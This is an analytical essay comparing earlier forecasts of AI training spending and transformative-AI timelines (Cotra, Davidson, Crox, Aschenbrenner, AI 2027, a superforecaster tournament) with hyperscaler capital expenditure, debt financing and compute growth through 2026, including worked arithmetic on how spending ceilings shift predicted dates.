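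It is harder to say whether AI had reached the 6 percent threshold, because revenue is a poor test. The threshold concerns what AI could do after a year of adjustment, but companies take time to adopt a technology and pay much less for it than the wages it might replace. OpenAI's revenue in spring 2026 was running at about $25 billion a year, less than 1 percent of the $3 trillion that 6 percent of the world's cognitive work would be worth. Investors, then, didn't wait for AI to earn anything like trillions of dollars before spending on that scale.

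John Crox, who updated Davidson's model in 2025, did not think the wake-up had happened yet and expected it in 2026. He took it to mean trillions of dollars spread across the whole supply chain, and in early 2025 companies had announced hundreds of billions, mostly for chips. Whether the wake-up had already happened or would come in 2026, Davidson's date of around 2034 was too late by most of a decade.

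From GPT-4 in August 2022 to Grok 4 in July 2025, the cost of the largest run grew about 1.9× a year at rental prices and 2.4× by amortised cost. These rates are close to the 2.1× Davidson expected before wake-up and below the 2.6× to 3.7× he expected after it, so the largest runs alone show no sign of a wake-up.

Developers' total compute bills tripled or quadrupled each year, as fast as Davidson had in mind or slightly faster. But this money also paid for experiments and for serving users, which aren't the main costs in his model. According to a comment on *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, under the model's default settings, training a system that can do all cognitive work costs about 13 orders of magnitude more than running one copy for a human working year. In 2025 OpenAI spent about as much on running its models for users as on all its research compute.

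The concentration of chips on a single training run that was supposed to drive the burst has barely begun. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI together had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s. That was probably less than half of the world's AI compute, which would put the world total above 10 million. Ten million H100s could supply 88 billion chip-hours in a year, and training Grok 4 took 246 million, or about 0.3 percent. Even if the world had only half as many chips during that training, the share would have been about 0.6 percent, far below Davidson's maximum of 10 percent.

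World spending on compute is the hardest input to score. Capital expenditure grew 70 percent a year, well above the rate that would have surprised Davidson. But he was estimating how many more chips the world could make, while capital expenditure also depends on chip prices and the cost of the buildings that house them. He also warned that AI chip production could grow quickly for a while by displacing other chips from existing factories. The four companies' accounts don't show how much each of these effects contributed to the growth.

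Davidson's dollar figures for the largest training run were too low mainly because he started from PaLM. Like the tournament's forecasters, he didn't know what GPT-4 had cost. Steady growth from $10 million in 2022 to $4 billion in 2030 gives about $95 million for 2025, a fifth of Grok 4's estimated cost. The same growth rate starting from GPT-4's $78 million gives about $740 million, which is about 50% too high.

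### Crox's update

Crox replaced the model's growth rates with estimates from Epoch AI. He also revised its estimate of how much compute full automation would take, based on what AI systems could do in late 2024.

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* puts growth in training compute at about 4× a year. Davidson used the same figure in a talk, *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*. Crox combined it with algorithms that improve about 3× a year, so effective compute grows about 12× a year. He put the original web model's rate at about 2.5×. This change alone moved the forecast for full automation from 2040 to late 2034.

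The 2.5× is probably a little low, since it seems to leave out cheaper chips. Davidson's rates for spending, chips and algorithms before wake-up multiply to about 3.4× a year. Even after wake-up, he expected only about 5× a year until AI began to help with the research. By Epoch AI's figures, effective compute was already growing more than twice as fast as that.

Measured in orders of magnitude, larger budgets account for only about an eighth of that gap between 3.4× and 12×. Algorithms account for about two thirds and cheaper compute for about a fifth. Crox assumed that spending on training grew about 2.5× a year, against Davidson's 2.1×, and that algorithms improved 3×, against about 1.3×.

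Crox left the growth rate of world spending on chips unchanged, because he didn't think the boom had yet meaningfully expanded chip production. He found that raising that rate after wake-up from 19 to 40 percent brought full automation only about four months closer.

The other change is more disputable. Crox estimated that the best models of late 2024 could automate about 2.5 percent of the tasks in AI research, and that they had taken about 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute. Using Davidson's assumptions about how much harder the remaining tasks would be, he calculated that full automation would take about 2 × 10³² FLOP instead of 10³⁶. This change alone moved the date to 2032, and the two changes together moved it to late 2028.

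The 2.5 percent was Crox's judgement, and he had only suggestive evidence for it. In one test he cited, AI systems matched human researchers who had about four hours for a task, but the humans did better when both had more time. He thought any figure from 1 to 10 percent was defensible, so he worked out three scenarios. Full automation came in 2026 in the aggressive scenario, in 2027 or 2028 in the central one, and around 2035 in the conservative one. His overall estimate was around 2030.

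In these scenarios Crox replaced the feedback between AI and spending with rates he set by hand, an adjustment he called "hacky". In the central scenario, growth in training compute slows from 4× a year to 3× in 2027 and 2.5× in 2030. He reasoned that at the current pace each leading company would need hundreds of billions of dollars for data centers by about 2030, and that nobody would pay so much unless full automation looked very close.

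### A $10 billion data center

In Crox's central scenario, the leading models of 2027 train in data centers that cost about $10 billion to build. He thought this was easily affordable because Google alone had spent $47 billion on research and development in a year.

Crox's figure of $10 billion was out of date before 2027. Amazon's New Carlisle campus had cost $35 billion by September 2026. His estimate of electricity use was better. He expected the data centers to draw between hundreds of megawatts and a few gigawatts, and New Carlisle had about 1.1 gigawatts. At the typical price of $38 billion per gigawatt, $10 billion would buy only about 260 megawatts, near the bottom of his range.

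When a reader raised the point, Crox agreed that the data centers would very likely cost more than he had written. He added that the forecast might still be right in one respect, because GPT-4.5 had used only about 5 percent of OpenAI's compute budget, and he had imagined a single training run using closer to half.

The arithmetic supports him. At New Carlisle's price of about $50,000 per H100-equivalent, $10 billion buys the equivalent of 200,000 H100s. In three months these could supply about 440 million chip-hours, nearly twice what was used to train Grok 4. At $2 per chip-hour, a training run of that size would cost almost $900 million, which is plausible for a leading run in 2027 and close to the long-run trend in training costs.

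But, as Crox acknowledged, this weakens his argument that developers could easily afford the scenario. A company that wants one $900 million run also has to pay for the rest of its research and for serving its users. If the run accounts for 5 percent of its compute spending, the total is about $18 billion a year. By 2026 OpenAI was planning to spend far more than that, so the money was available, but Crox's $10 billion is a poor guide to how much of it a developer would need.

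### Aschenbrenner's table

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had commented on Davidson's report, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. By then the boom was visible in company accounts. He extrapolated the world's yearly investment in AI and the size of the largest training cluster (a group of connected chips that can work on one model).

| Quantity | Aschenbrenner's figure | Closest evidence |
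|---|---|---|
| AI investment, 2024 | about $150 billion | about $250 billion of capital expenditure at four companies, only part of it for AI |
| AI investment, 2026 | about $500 billion | approaching $1 trillion worldwide |
| Largest cluster, 2024 | about 100,000 H100-equivalents, costing billions of dollars | 40,000–100,000 H100s for GPT-4.5 |
| Largest cluster, 2026 | about 1 million H100-equivalents, 1 gigawatt, tens of billions of dollars | New Carlisle: 700,000, 1.1 gigawatts, $35 billion |

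Aschenbrenner's cluster forecast for 2026 was very accurate. New Carlisle matches it on electricity and cost and comes reasonably close on computing power, and SpaceX was aiming for about 1.4 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2. Aschenbrenner had assumed that the largest cluster would keep growing tenfold every two years, which many readers in 2024 would have found unrealistic.

His figure for total investment in 2026 was about half of Epoch AI's estimate. Some of that gap may exist because people define AI spending differently. But even excluding Amazon's spending outside its cloud business, such as on warehouses, the four largest companies were on course to spend more than $600 billion in 2026. Davidson, Crox and Aschenbrenner used very different methods, but each forecast at least one main dollar figure too low.

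Aschenbrenner was right that companies would build clusters of a million H100-equivalents, but there is no sign that any of them devoted one to training a single model for three months. At $2 per chip-hour, such a run would have cost about $4.4 billion, well above $3 billion, the top of the plausible range for 2026.

### The figures in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, is a month-by-month scenario about a fictional leading AI company called OpenBrain. In late 2025 OpenBrain's data centers have the equivalent of 2.5 million H100s, draw 2 gigawatts and have cost $100 billion so far. The company has trained its latest public model with 10²⁷ FLOP, and its new data centers will be able to train one with 10²⁸.

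OpenAI, the natural company to compare, had 1.9 gigawatts of power and the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, or perhaps 2.2 million including the machines Microsoft used to offer OpenAI's models. At $38 billion per gigawatt, data centers of that size would cost about $72 billion. The scenario was almost exactly right about power and moderately too high on chips and cost, although it was forecasting only about eight months ahead.

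AI 2027 was further off on the size of the training run. Grok 4 used about half of the scenario's 10²⁷ FLOP, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 probably used between a sixth and a quarter of it. At Grok 4's cost per FLOP, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have cost about $1 billion, which is what Cotra forecast in 2020 for 2025.

In early 2026 the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind AI 2027, graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. It estimated that measurable progress had run at very roughly 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. It also estimated that nobody had trained a model much larger than GPT-4.5, so the predicted 10²⁷ FLOP model had not arrived, as far as anyone outside the companies could tell.

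OpenAI had enough chips at the end of 2025 for a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP. At 40 percent of peak speed, a run that size takes about 700 million H100-hours, which those chips could have supplied in about 17 days. The 10²⁸ FLOP run that OpenBrain was preparing for would have occupied the same chips for almost six months.

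## Spending ceilings and how the money was found

If spending rises every year in a forecast, the forecaster has to set a ceiling, or training budgets eventually exceed the whole economy. Cotra and Heim capped spending at about 1 percent of US GDP, citing or echoing the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. For a single company, Carey based the limit on its research budget, while Cotra looked at its cash and how much it could borrow. She also suggested starting from the revenue a transformative model could earn.

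In late 2026 the largest training run probably still cost less than 1% of the GDP ceiling. The hyperscalers' total investment, which the ceiling was not meant to cover, was more than twice the ceiling, and the companies were borrowing heavily to pay for it.

### Manhattan, Apollo and the hyperscalers

The Manhattan Project and the Apollo program each took 0.4 percent of US GDP in their peak years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion between 1942 and 1946, or about 1 percent of one year's GDP, which averaged about $210 billion over that period. Apollo cost $19.4 billion between 1960 and 1973, or about 2.4 percent of GDP in 1966, its peak year. Casey Dreier's broader count for the Planetary Society, which includes the earlier Gemini flights, totals $28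 billion, equivalent to $717 billion, or about 3.4 percent of GDP, in the 2020 economy.

Some accounts give higher shares of GDP. The 1.7 percent figure for the Manhattan Project is right only if one divides the project's cost by the smaller GDP of 1941. The 3.6 percent figure for Apollo's four peak years would require an average of 0.9 percent a year, more than twice the actual peak.

A ceiling of 1 percent of GDP for one training run is generous, because such a run would use about as large a share of the economy in a few months as the Manhattan Project did in five years.

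| Spending | Amount | Share of one year's US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak year | – | 0.4 percent |
| Manhattan Project, total | $2.2 billion | about 1 percent |
| Apollo, peak year | $3.0 billion | 0.4 percent |
| Apollo, total | $19.4 billion | about 2.4 percent |
| Grok 4's training run, 2025 | $490 million | 0.0016 percent |
| Largest training run of 2026, highest plausible cost | $3 billion | 0.01 percent |
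| New Carlisle data center | $35 billion | 0.1 percent |
| Amazon's capex, 2026 | $220 billion | 0.7 percent |
| Capex of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, 2026 | $720–740 billion | 2.3 percent |

The shares for 2026 assume a US GDP of about $32 trillion. As a share of GDP, the four companies' combined capex is almost six times the peak of either project. Meta plans to spend the least of the four, and its capex alone is slightly more than 0.4 percent of GDP.

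The comparison with Apollo is less remarkable than it looks, because the same four companies already spent about 0.45 percent of GDP in 2020, on warehouses and ordinary cloud computing among other things. The fivefold rise since then is unusual. Spending as a share of GDP also overstates how much of the American economy is working on AI. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) points out that much of the AI investment went on imported goods, so its net contribution to GDP was more modest.

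None of this spending exceeds Cotra's cap, which in 2026 would allow about $320 billion, or 1 percent of GDP, for a single training run. Grok 4 cost about 1/650 of that. The New Carlisle campus is the closest thing to a single large investment, at $35 billion or a tenth of a percent of GDP, but that is the price of a site that can train many models and also serve users. At the typical cost of $38 billion per gigawatt, a data center would need more than 8 gigawatts of capacity to cost 1 percent of GDP.

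### From cash to debt

The hyperscalers could pay for the early years of the boom out of what their businesses earned, and they started with a great deal of cash. S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) calculates that in 2021 S&P 500 companies held 3.3 times as much cash as they spent on capex, three times the ratio at the peak of the dot-com boom.

In June 2026 Epoch AI estimated when capital expenditure (capex) at Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before any investment. It measured capex as cash payments for property and equipment. From the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, operating cash flow grew about 23 percent a year and capex about 70 percent. If both trends continued, capex would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

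Starting the cash-flow trend earlier puts the crossing anywhere between the second and fourth quarters, and adjusting for the seasons delays it by about a quarter. The date also varies by company. Oracle had already crossed, and Amazon was crossing at the time. On Epoch AI's trends, Alphabet would cross in early 2027, Meta in the third quarter of 2027 and Microsoft in 2028.

The four largest companies' capex seems to have overtaken their operating cash flow when forecast. According to Fitzgerald, by October their free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capex) over the previous twelve months had fallen to $62 billion, from $151 billion a quarter earlier and $209 billion a year earlier. The drop of nearly $90 billion in one quarter means that free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026 was that much lower than in the same quarter of 2025. The companies had been generating about $52 billion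 a quarter at that time, so in the third quarter of 2026 they almost certainly spent more than they took in.

Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow that quarter. Alphabet was about half a year ahead of Epoch AI's trend, and Meta was a full year ahead. Part of Alphabet's shortfall came from a European fine and a bill for chips it planned to sell. All five companies were still profitable in June, when Epoch AI made its estimate. They pay for a data center up front but deduct its cost from profits over several years.

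Debt covered much of the difference. New borrowing rose from 9 percent of the five companies' capex in their 2024 financial years to 32 percent in the year to mid-2026, according to FactSet (2026). The companies issued $136 billion of bonds and other debt in 2025 and nearly $200 billion in the first half of 2026, and cut back on buying their own shares, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026). Alphabet also raised $84.75 billion by selling shares in June, the largest such sale by a listed company. A little over half of that was for general purposes such as AI capex, and most of the rest was to cover taxes on employees' share awards.

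Cotra guessed that one large technology company might borrow $100 billion to $500 billion for a transformative AI project. The five companies' debts came to about $700 billion, including older borrowing for other purposes. That is an average of $140 billion each, near the bottom of her range. They could borrow more by the usual measures. According to FactSet, every company except Oracle owed about a year's earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, or less. Oracle owed far more relative to its earnings, and S&P cut its credit rating in July to one step above speculative grade.

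Debt is only part of what the companies owe. FactSet counts about $820 billion of lease-related commitments, mostly for data centers, that don't yet appear on the five companies' balance sheets. At the end of September, Alphabet alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and $152 billion of other obligations, including leases that had not begun. According to EconoTimes' *S&P Executive Says Hyperscalers May Carry More AI Debt Than Is Visible* (2026), an S&P official warned in October that the hyperscalers' AI-related debt exposure might be larger than public information suggests. A ceiling based on a company's cash, as Cotra's partly was, would miss most of these commitments.

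### How Anthropic borrowed $50 billion

AI developers have much weaker finances than the hyperscalers, which makes it harder for them to borrow. In November 2025, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American data centers, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind these plans, but Anthropic itself had to borrow almost none of it.

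Lenders led by funds that Apollo manages committed $34.5 billion, mostly for chips, to a company set up for this one deal. The company buys more than a gigawatt's worth of Google's TPU chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments repay the lenders, and the chips serve as collateral. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the machines arrive, with about $24 billion due by summer 2027. Much of the total had therefore not been released when Epoch AI wrote about the deal in August.

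Broadcom, which profits when Google deploys more TPUs, agreed to cover losses on $30 billion of the loan. Lenders accepted 5.75 percent interest on most of that $30 billion but wanted 8.5 percent on the $4.5 billion Broadcom did not cover. Broadcom's promise lowered the rate by at most 2.75 percentage points, because part of the difference reflects that the lenders it protects are also first in line for repayment.

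A further $15.2 billion went to companies building five data centers. The firm Fluidstack will rent them and lease the capacity to Anthropic, and Google has promised to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying. At one site, the debt carries 7.75 percent interest, so lenders evidently saw considerable risk even with Google's support.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute for frontier developers. The evidence supports this for deals of this size, especially since lenders arranged much of the debt in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue jumped. But Broadcom guaranteed 87 percent of the chip loan, and lenders relied on Anthropic and the chips alone for only $4.5 billion. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to support more than 20 gigawatts of such projects through 2028. At the typical price, that would cost about $760 billion, and it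 is unclear whether suppliers can guarantee close to that much.

So much money was also available because lenders had collateral. Cotra had imagined a company borrowing for one risky venture. If a training run fails, a lender can't recover the electricity and chip-hours it used, but a data center keeps much of its value, and its owner can rent it to another tenant. For example, SpaceXAI has agreed to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI.

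### Revenue, and what the machines are for

By May 2026 Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $47 billion, more than five times its level at the end of 2025. If its gross margin was still about 40 percent, as press reports had suggested for 2025, that left about $19 billion a year after the cost of serving customers. A $3 billion training run would use about two months of that money. Anthropic's revenue could therefore have paid for a much more expensive run than any known to have taken place.

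Revenue limits the rest of a developer's spending much more tightly. Anthropic's compute bill was nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, when the company made an operating loss. Its purchase commitments and leases of $895 billion were about 19 times its annualised revenue in May. Developers also have to order capacity before they know how many customers will want it. Dario Amodei said there was "no hedge on earth" against buying too much, according to Axios, and suggested he would rather lose some customers for a while than take that risk.

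Much of this capacity is for selling AI and other computing services. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which rents out chips and also serves some of Google's own models. Amazon expects its cloud division to grow by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors, "We can fund this plan." FactSet cites reports that Meta was also planning to sell its spare AI compute.

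The Manhattan Project and Apollo each had a single goal, and the government was the only customer. The Congressional Research Service contrasts them with federal energy research, whose results have to sell in an ordinary market. The AI boom is closer to energy research in this respect, though private companies pay for it. Most of the older forecasts described how much someone would risk on one model, not an industry that borrows against future sales to millions of users. In Kokotajlo's story, revenue covers training costs, and in Davidson's forecast, investment speeds up as AI becomes more valuable, but neither estimated the cost of serving users.

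### Near the limit, or moving it?

The strongest evidence that spending is nearing a limit is that the gap between capex and cash flow is expected to last. After the October results, analysts raised their forecasts for the five companies over the 2026 to 2028 financial years by $189 billion for capex but only $102 billion for operating cash flow, according to a Chinese report on S&P's data, 金融界's *5.8万亿美元砸向AI！五大云厂商资本开支将耗尽经营现金流，2028年净债务预测翻倍* (2026). Capex is forecast to use up all of the companies' operating cash flow over those three years. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) adds SpaceX to the group and forecasts negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and no recovery until 2029.

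That recovery depends on AI revenue accelerating in 2028 while capex growth slows, as S&P Global Ratings generally assumes in its models. If revenue disappoints, the companies will have borrowed to buy machines that lose value quickly. FactSet estimates that computing equipment makes up about 60 percent of capex in 2026, compared with 43 percent in 2022. Companies assume these machines will last five or six years. If they last only three or four, profits will be much lower, though rental and resale prices for older chips such as the A100 and H100 have held up well so far.

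However, people have repeatedly predicted too early that AI spending would reach a limit. The Next Web (2026) reports that Wall Street's consensus for AI capex in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July. The January estimate was about a third below the July one, even though the year had already begun. Higher prices for memory chips explain some of the rise, so not all of the extra money bought extra computing.

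S&P Global's research found that investment had reached historically extreme levels relative to depreciation but was not yet financed in the way that made the dot-com boom fragile. S&P Global identified the main risk as a shift from cash to debt before the returns arrive. That shift was already well under way when the research came out.

Forecasts for 2027 still have spending rising quickly:

| Forecaster | Companies | 2026 | 2027 |
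|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzgerald | Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta | $720–740 billion | about $1 trillion |
| S&P Global Ratings | the same four, Oracle and SpaceX | – | over $1.3 trillion |
| TrendForce | the same four, Oracle and four Chinese companies | $957 billion | over $1.5 trillion |

The research firm TrendForce raised its forecast for growth in hyperscaler capex in 2027 from 50 to 60 percent, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. That would still be a marked slowdown from the 106 percent it gives for 2026. Fitzgerald's forecast implies growth of only about 37 percent.

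Analysts expect a sharper slowdown after that. They forecast that the five companies will spend $5.8 trillion from 2026 to 2030, up from the $5.3 trillion they expected in August. With 2026 spending at $690 billion to $800 billion, depending on whether finance leases are included, this total is consistent with average growth of roughly 20 to 25 percent a year. Growth of 70 percent a year would take the total well above $10 trillion.

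### Growing from a trillion dollars

Worldwide AI investment was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, about 3 percent of US GDP. To see what different growth rates would mean, suppose that US GDP grows 6 percent a year in current dollars, close to the 6.2 percent rate for the third quarter in the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Then:

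*investment as a share of GDP in 2030 = $1 trillion × (yearly growth factor)⁴ ÷ ($32 trillion × 1.06⁴)*

| Growth in investment | Investment in 2028 | Investment in 2030 | Relative to US GDP in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2× a year | $1.4 trillion | $2.1 trillion | 5 percent |
| 1.7× a year | $2.9 trillion | $8.4 trillion | 21 percent |
| 2× a year | $4 trillion | $16 trillion | 40 percent |
| 2.9× a year | $8.4 trillion | $71 trillion | 175 percent |

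The investment is worldwide, so its share of the world economy would be about a third of these percentages or less. Even so, it could hardly keep growing by 70 percent a year until 2030 unless AI made the economy grow much faster.

The last row shows the spending needed for the world's AI compute to grow 4× a year, the rate at which OpenAI's has recently grown, if each dollar buys 1.38 times as much compute every year. OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to grow faster than the industry because their share of the world's working AI compute was small, about 15 to 20 percent at the end of 2025. In an example from Epoch AI, their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, so their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the world's total, so a slowdown in the industry's investment would slow their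 growth a few years later.

The largest training run would take longer still to reach 1 percent of US GDP. If it cost $1 billion in 2026 and its cost kept growing 2.4× a year, it would reach that level in about 2033, at roughly $460 billion. Even if world investment in AI grew only 20 percent a year until then, the run would cost about an eighth of that year's investment. That share is slightly more than the tenth of the world's computing power that Davidson thought one run could use.

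## How the spending assumption moved the predicted dates

Cotra and several later forecasters expected transformative AI once a developer could afford to train it, so their predicted dates depended partly on how much they expected developers to spend. Spending forecasts as low as those of the 2022 tournament would delay Cotra's date by decades. Using the faster growth that actually occurred hardly brings her date forward, because her model limits a training run to 1 percent of US GDP, and spending reaches that limit before 2050 even without the faster growth.

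### From growth rates to a date

Effective compute is a product of three factors, so their doubling rates add up. If spending doubles every *s* years, price-performance every *p* years and the efficiency of algorithms every *a* years, then:

*doublings of effective compute per year = 1/s + 1/p + 1/a*

A factor of ten is 3.32 doublings, so the wait for a training run of a given size is:

*years = 3.32 × log₁₀(compute required ÷ compute affordable now) ÷ doublings per year*

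In Cotra's model, spending doubles every 2 years after 2025 and price-performance every 2.5 years. Better algorithms halve the compute required every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the biological anchor, and 2.8 is a reasonable middle value. Together, these make effective compute double 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.36 = 1.26 times a year, so it grows tenfold every 2.6 years.

The tournament's superforecasters expected much slower growth in spending and price-performance. In Hadshar's conversion of their answers, spending doubles every 8.4 years and price-performance every 4.1 years. But they expected algorithms to improve faster, halving the compute required every 1.6 years. Together, the three rates add up to 0.12 + 0.24 + 0.63 = 0.99 doublings a year, or one order of magnitude every 3.4 years.

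If transformative AI takes 10³⁵ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which is within Cotra's central range, her figures imply that it becomes affordable in 2047. For 2025, she has $1 billion of spending at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, which buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 8.4 orders of magnitude, or 27.9 doublings, short of the requirement, and the amount of compute bought doubles 1.26 times a year.

The superforecasters assumed spending of $35 million at 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, which buys 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Their budget is 4.8 doublings smaller than Cotra's, but their cheaper compute makes up 0.8 of a doubling. They need 31.9 more doublings, which takes until 2057 at their growth rate.

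By this arithmetic, the tournament's figures delay the date by ten years, while Hadshar's recalculation with Cotra's full model delays it by about 40. Most of the difference comes from two ceilings in the model.

### Two ceilings

In this example, spending reaches Cotra's ceiling of 1 percent of US GDP in about 2042. After that, it grows only 3 percent a year, which is 0.04 doublings a year instead of 0.5. Effective compute still grows by 0.8 doublings a year because prices keep falling and algorithms keep improving. The ceiling moves the predicted date from 2047 to 2050, which is Cotra's own median.

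Spending in the tournament's forecast never gets near that ceiling, but a ceiling on algorithms has a large effect on the predicted date. The version of the model used for the recalculation limits the total gain from better algorithms to between 100-fold and 100,000-fold, depending on the anchor, and to 1,000-fold for the anchor with the most weight. At the superforecasters' pace, algorithms reach the 1,000-fold limit in 16 years, around 2041. After that, effective compute grows by only 0.36 doublings a year, so each tenfold increase takes about nine years. The predicted date in the example is then 2086, when the largest training run would cost about $5 billion.

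The full model, which uses a range of compute requirements instead of a single figure, gives a similar result. With the superforecasters' median inputs, Hadshar reports a median of about 2090, and a 3 percent chance that the required compute is affordable by 2030, 20 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2100. The median moves to about 2065 if each input is set to the end of its 90 percent range that favours early AI, and past 2100 if each is set to the other end. The tournament's experts gave figures closer to Cotra's, but their median forecasts led to similar dates.

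Spending growth was the largest single reason for the gap between Cotra's dates and the tournament's. The example gives the same answer if one swaps the inputs one at a time:

| Input | Cotra's inputs, with this one from the tournament | Tournament's inputs, with this one from Cotra |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 2050 | 2086 |
| Growth in spending | 2060 | 2057 |
| Starting budget | 2051 | 2072 |
| Growth in price-performance | 2060 | 2067 |
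| Starting price-performance | 2049 | 2088 |
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | 2047 | 2086 |

Replacing the tournament's spending growth with Cotra's moves its predicted date 29 years earlier, while the reverse swap moves hers only ten years later. Her date moves less because prices and algorithms in her forecast are improving quickly enough to make up for lost spending. In the tournament's forecast, algorithms have stopped improving and prices fall slowly, so each missing doubling of the budget delays the date by almost three years.

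The effect of the starting budget also varies, depending on how fast spending grows. A first run costing $35 million instead of $1 billion delays Cotra's date by about a year, because spending that doubles every two years nearly reaches the ceiling by 2051. With the tournament's slow growth, the same difference delays the date by 13 years.

The ceiling on algorithms also explains why a robustness check in Hadshar's comparison barely changed the results. The tournament had asked about algorithms for classifying images, and Cotra thought progress on such a narrow task would be faster than progress towards transformative AI. Hadshar therefore slowed the forecast progress in algorithms by a factor of 1.7. In the example, the slower progress still reaches the 1,000-fold ceiling in about 2052, long before 2086, so the date doesn't change.

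The superforecasters themselves expected transformative AI later than these dates. In a survey at the end of the tournament, their median probability of transformative AI by 2070 was 3.75 percent, compared with about 35 percent from Cotra's model with their inputs. The survey defined transformative AI as a rise of more than 15 percent in world GDP in one year. The model gives late dates because the spending forecasts were low, but the superforecasters evidently had other reasons for expecting even later ones.

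### What Cotra got wrong

In a February 2026 retrospective on Cotra's report, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, blamed the estimate of algorithmic progress instead. He judged that Cotra and Davidson had been close on spending and price-performance but had expected algorithms to improve about 1.3× a year, when the actual rate was about 3×.

This is compatible with Hadshar's finding because Hadshar and Alexander made different comparisons. Hadshar compared Cotra's forecast with the tournament's. The superforecasters expected faster progress in algorithms than Cotra did, so algorithms couldn't explain why their dates were later. Alexander compared Cotra's forecast with what happened, and the biggest discrepancy was in algorithms.

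| Yearly growth | Cotra, after 2025 | Tournament | Recent estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | 1.41× | 1.09× | 2.4× |
| Price-performance | 1.32× | 1.18× | 1.38× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.28× | 1.54× | 3× |
| Effective compute | 2.4× | 2.0× | 9.9× |
| Time for a factor of ten | 2.6 years | 3.4 years | 1 year |

Cotra expected spending to double ten times by 2025, and it doubled about nine times, so Alexander's verdict on spending is fair for that period. It is too generous about the growth rate she assumed afterwards. On a log scale, spending accounts for about 37 percent of the gap between her overall growth rate of 2.4× and the recent 9.9×, and algorithms account for about 60 percent.

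Cotra based her algorithm forecast mainly on a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019. The newest needed about 44 times less compute than AlexNet to reach AlexNet's performance, so the compute needed had halved roughly every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not optimise for it directly, whereas they had done so for image classification.

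That adjustment was in the wrong direction, although even the unadjusted figure gives only 1.7× a year. Alexander cites later research that found the measured rate varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Progress is slow on easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the efficiency gains, and faster at the frontier. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

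In the example, algorithms that improve 3× a year bring the date forward from 2050 to 2036, but only if they can improve without limit. If the 1,000-fold ceiling stays, they reach it in 2031 and the date moves only to 2047. Alexander writes that correcting this one parameter would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current expectations. His overall argument is plausible, but a user of the model would have had to raise the ceiling as well as the growth rate.

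He also relies on Crox's update, which he says gives a date of 2030 once Epoch AI's figures replace Davidson's. But faster growth alone moved the model's predicted date only to late 2034. Crox reached about 2030 by also lowering the estimate of how much compute full automation requires.

### Why the growth figures disagree

Alexander estimates that effective compute actually grew 10.7× a year and says Cotra and Davidson expected 3.6×. Crox put actual growth at about 12× and expected growth at about 2.5×. The two estimates of actual growth differ because Crox used the overall trend in training compute, about 4× a year, while Alexander multiplied growth in spending, price-performance and the length of training runs to get 3.6×. Both then multiplied by about 3 to account for better algorithms.

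The expected rates are harder to reconcile. Davidson's rates before wake-up, with cheaper chips included, give about 3.4×, near Alexander's 3.6×, but Cotra's rates after 2025 give only 2.4×. The 3.6× may be a mistake, since it is also Alexander's figure for the actual growth in physical compute.

None of this affects the argument much. A tenfold increase takes about 11 months at 12× a year and just under 12 months at 10.7×. It takes 1.8 years at 3.6×, so tripling the yearly multiple roughly halves the wait. (The wait depends on the logarithm of the multiple.)

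### What faster spending changes

The cost of the largest training runs grew about 2.4× a year from 2016. That is 1.26 doublings a year, two and a half times as many as Cotra assumed for the years after 2025. Changing only this input, and ignoring the spending ceiling, moves the example's date a little over eight years earlier, from 2047 to 2039.

With spending capped at 1 percent of US GDP, the gain disappears. Spending starts at $1 billion in 2025 and reaches the cap in 2031 instead of 2042. By 2050, spending has been at the cap for years in both versions and covers the same training run, so the predicted date is still 2050.

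Faster spending helps only if the required run is small enough for a developer to afford it before Cotra's slower budget reaches the ceiling, or soon afterwards:

| Compute required (2020 algorithms) | Date with Cotra's spending growth | Date with 2.4× a year | Years gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ FLOP | 2034 | 2031 | 3 |
| 10³² FLOP | 2039 | 2037 | 2 |
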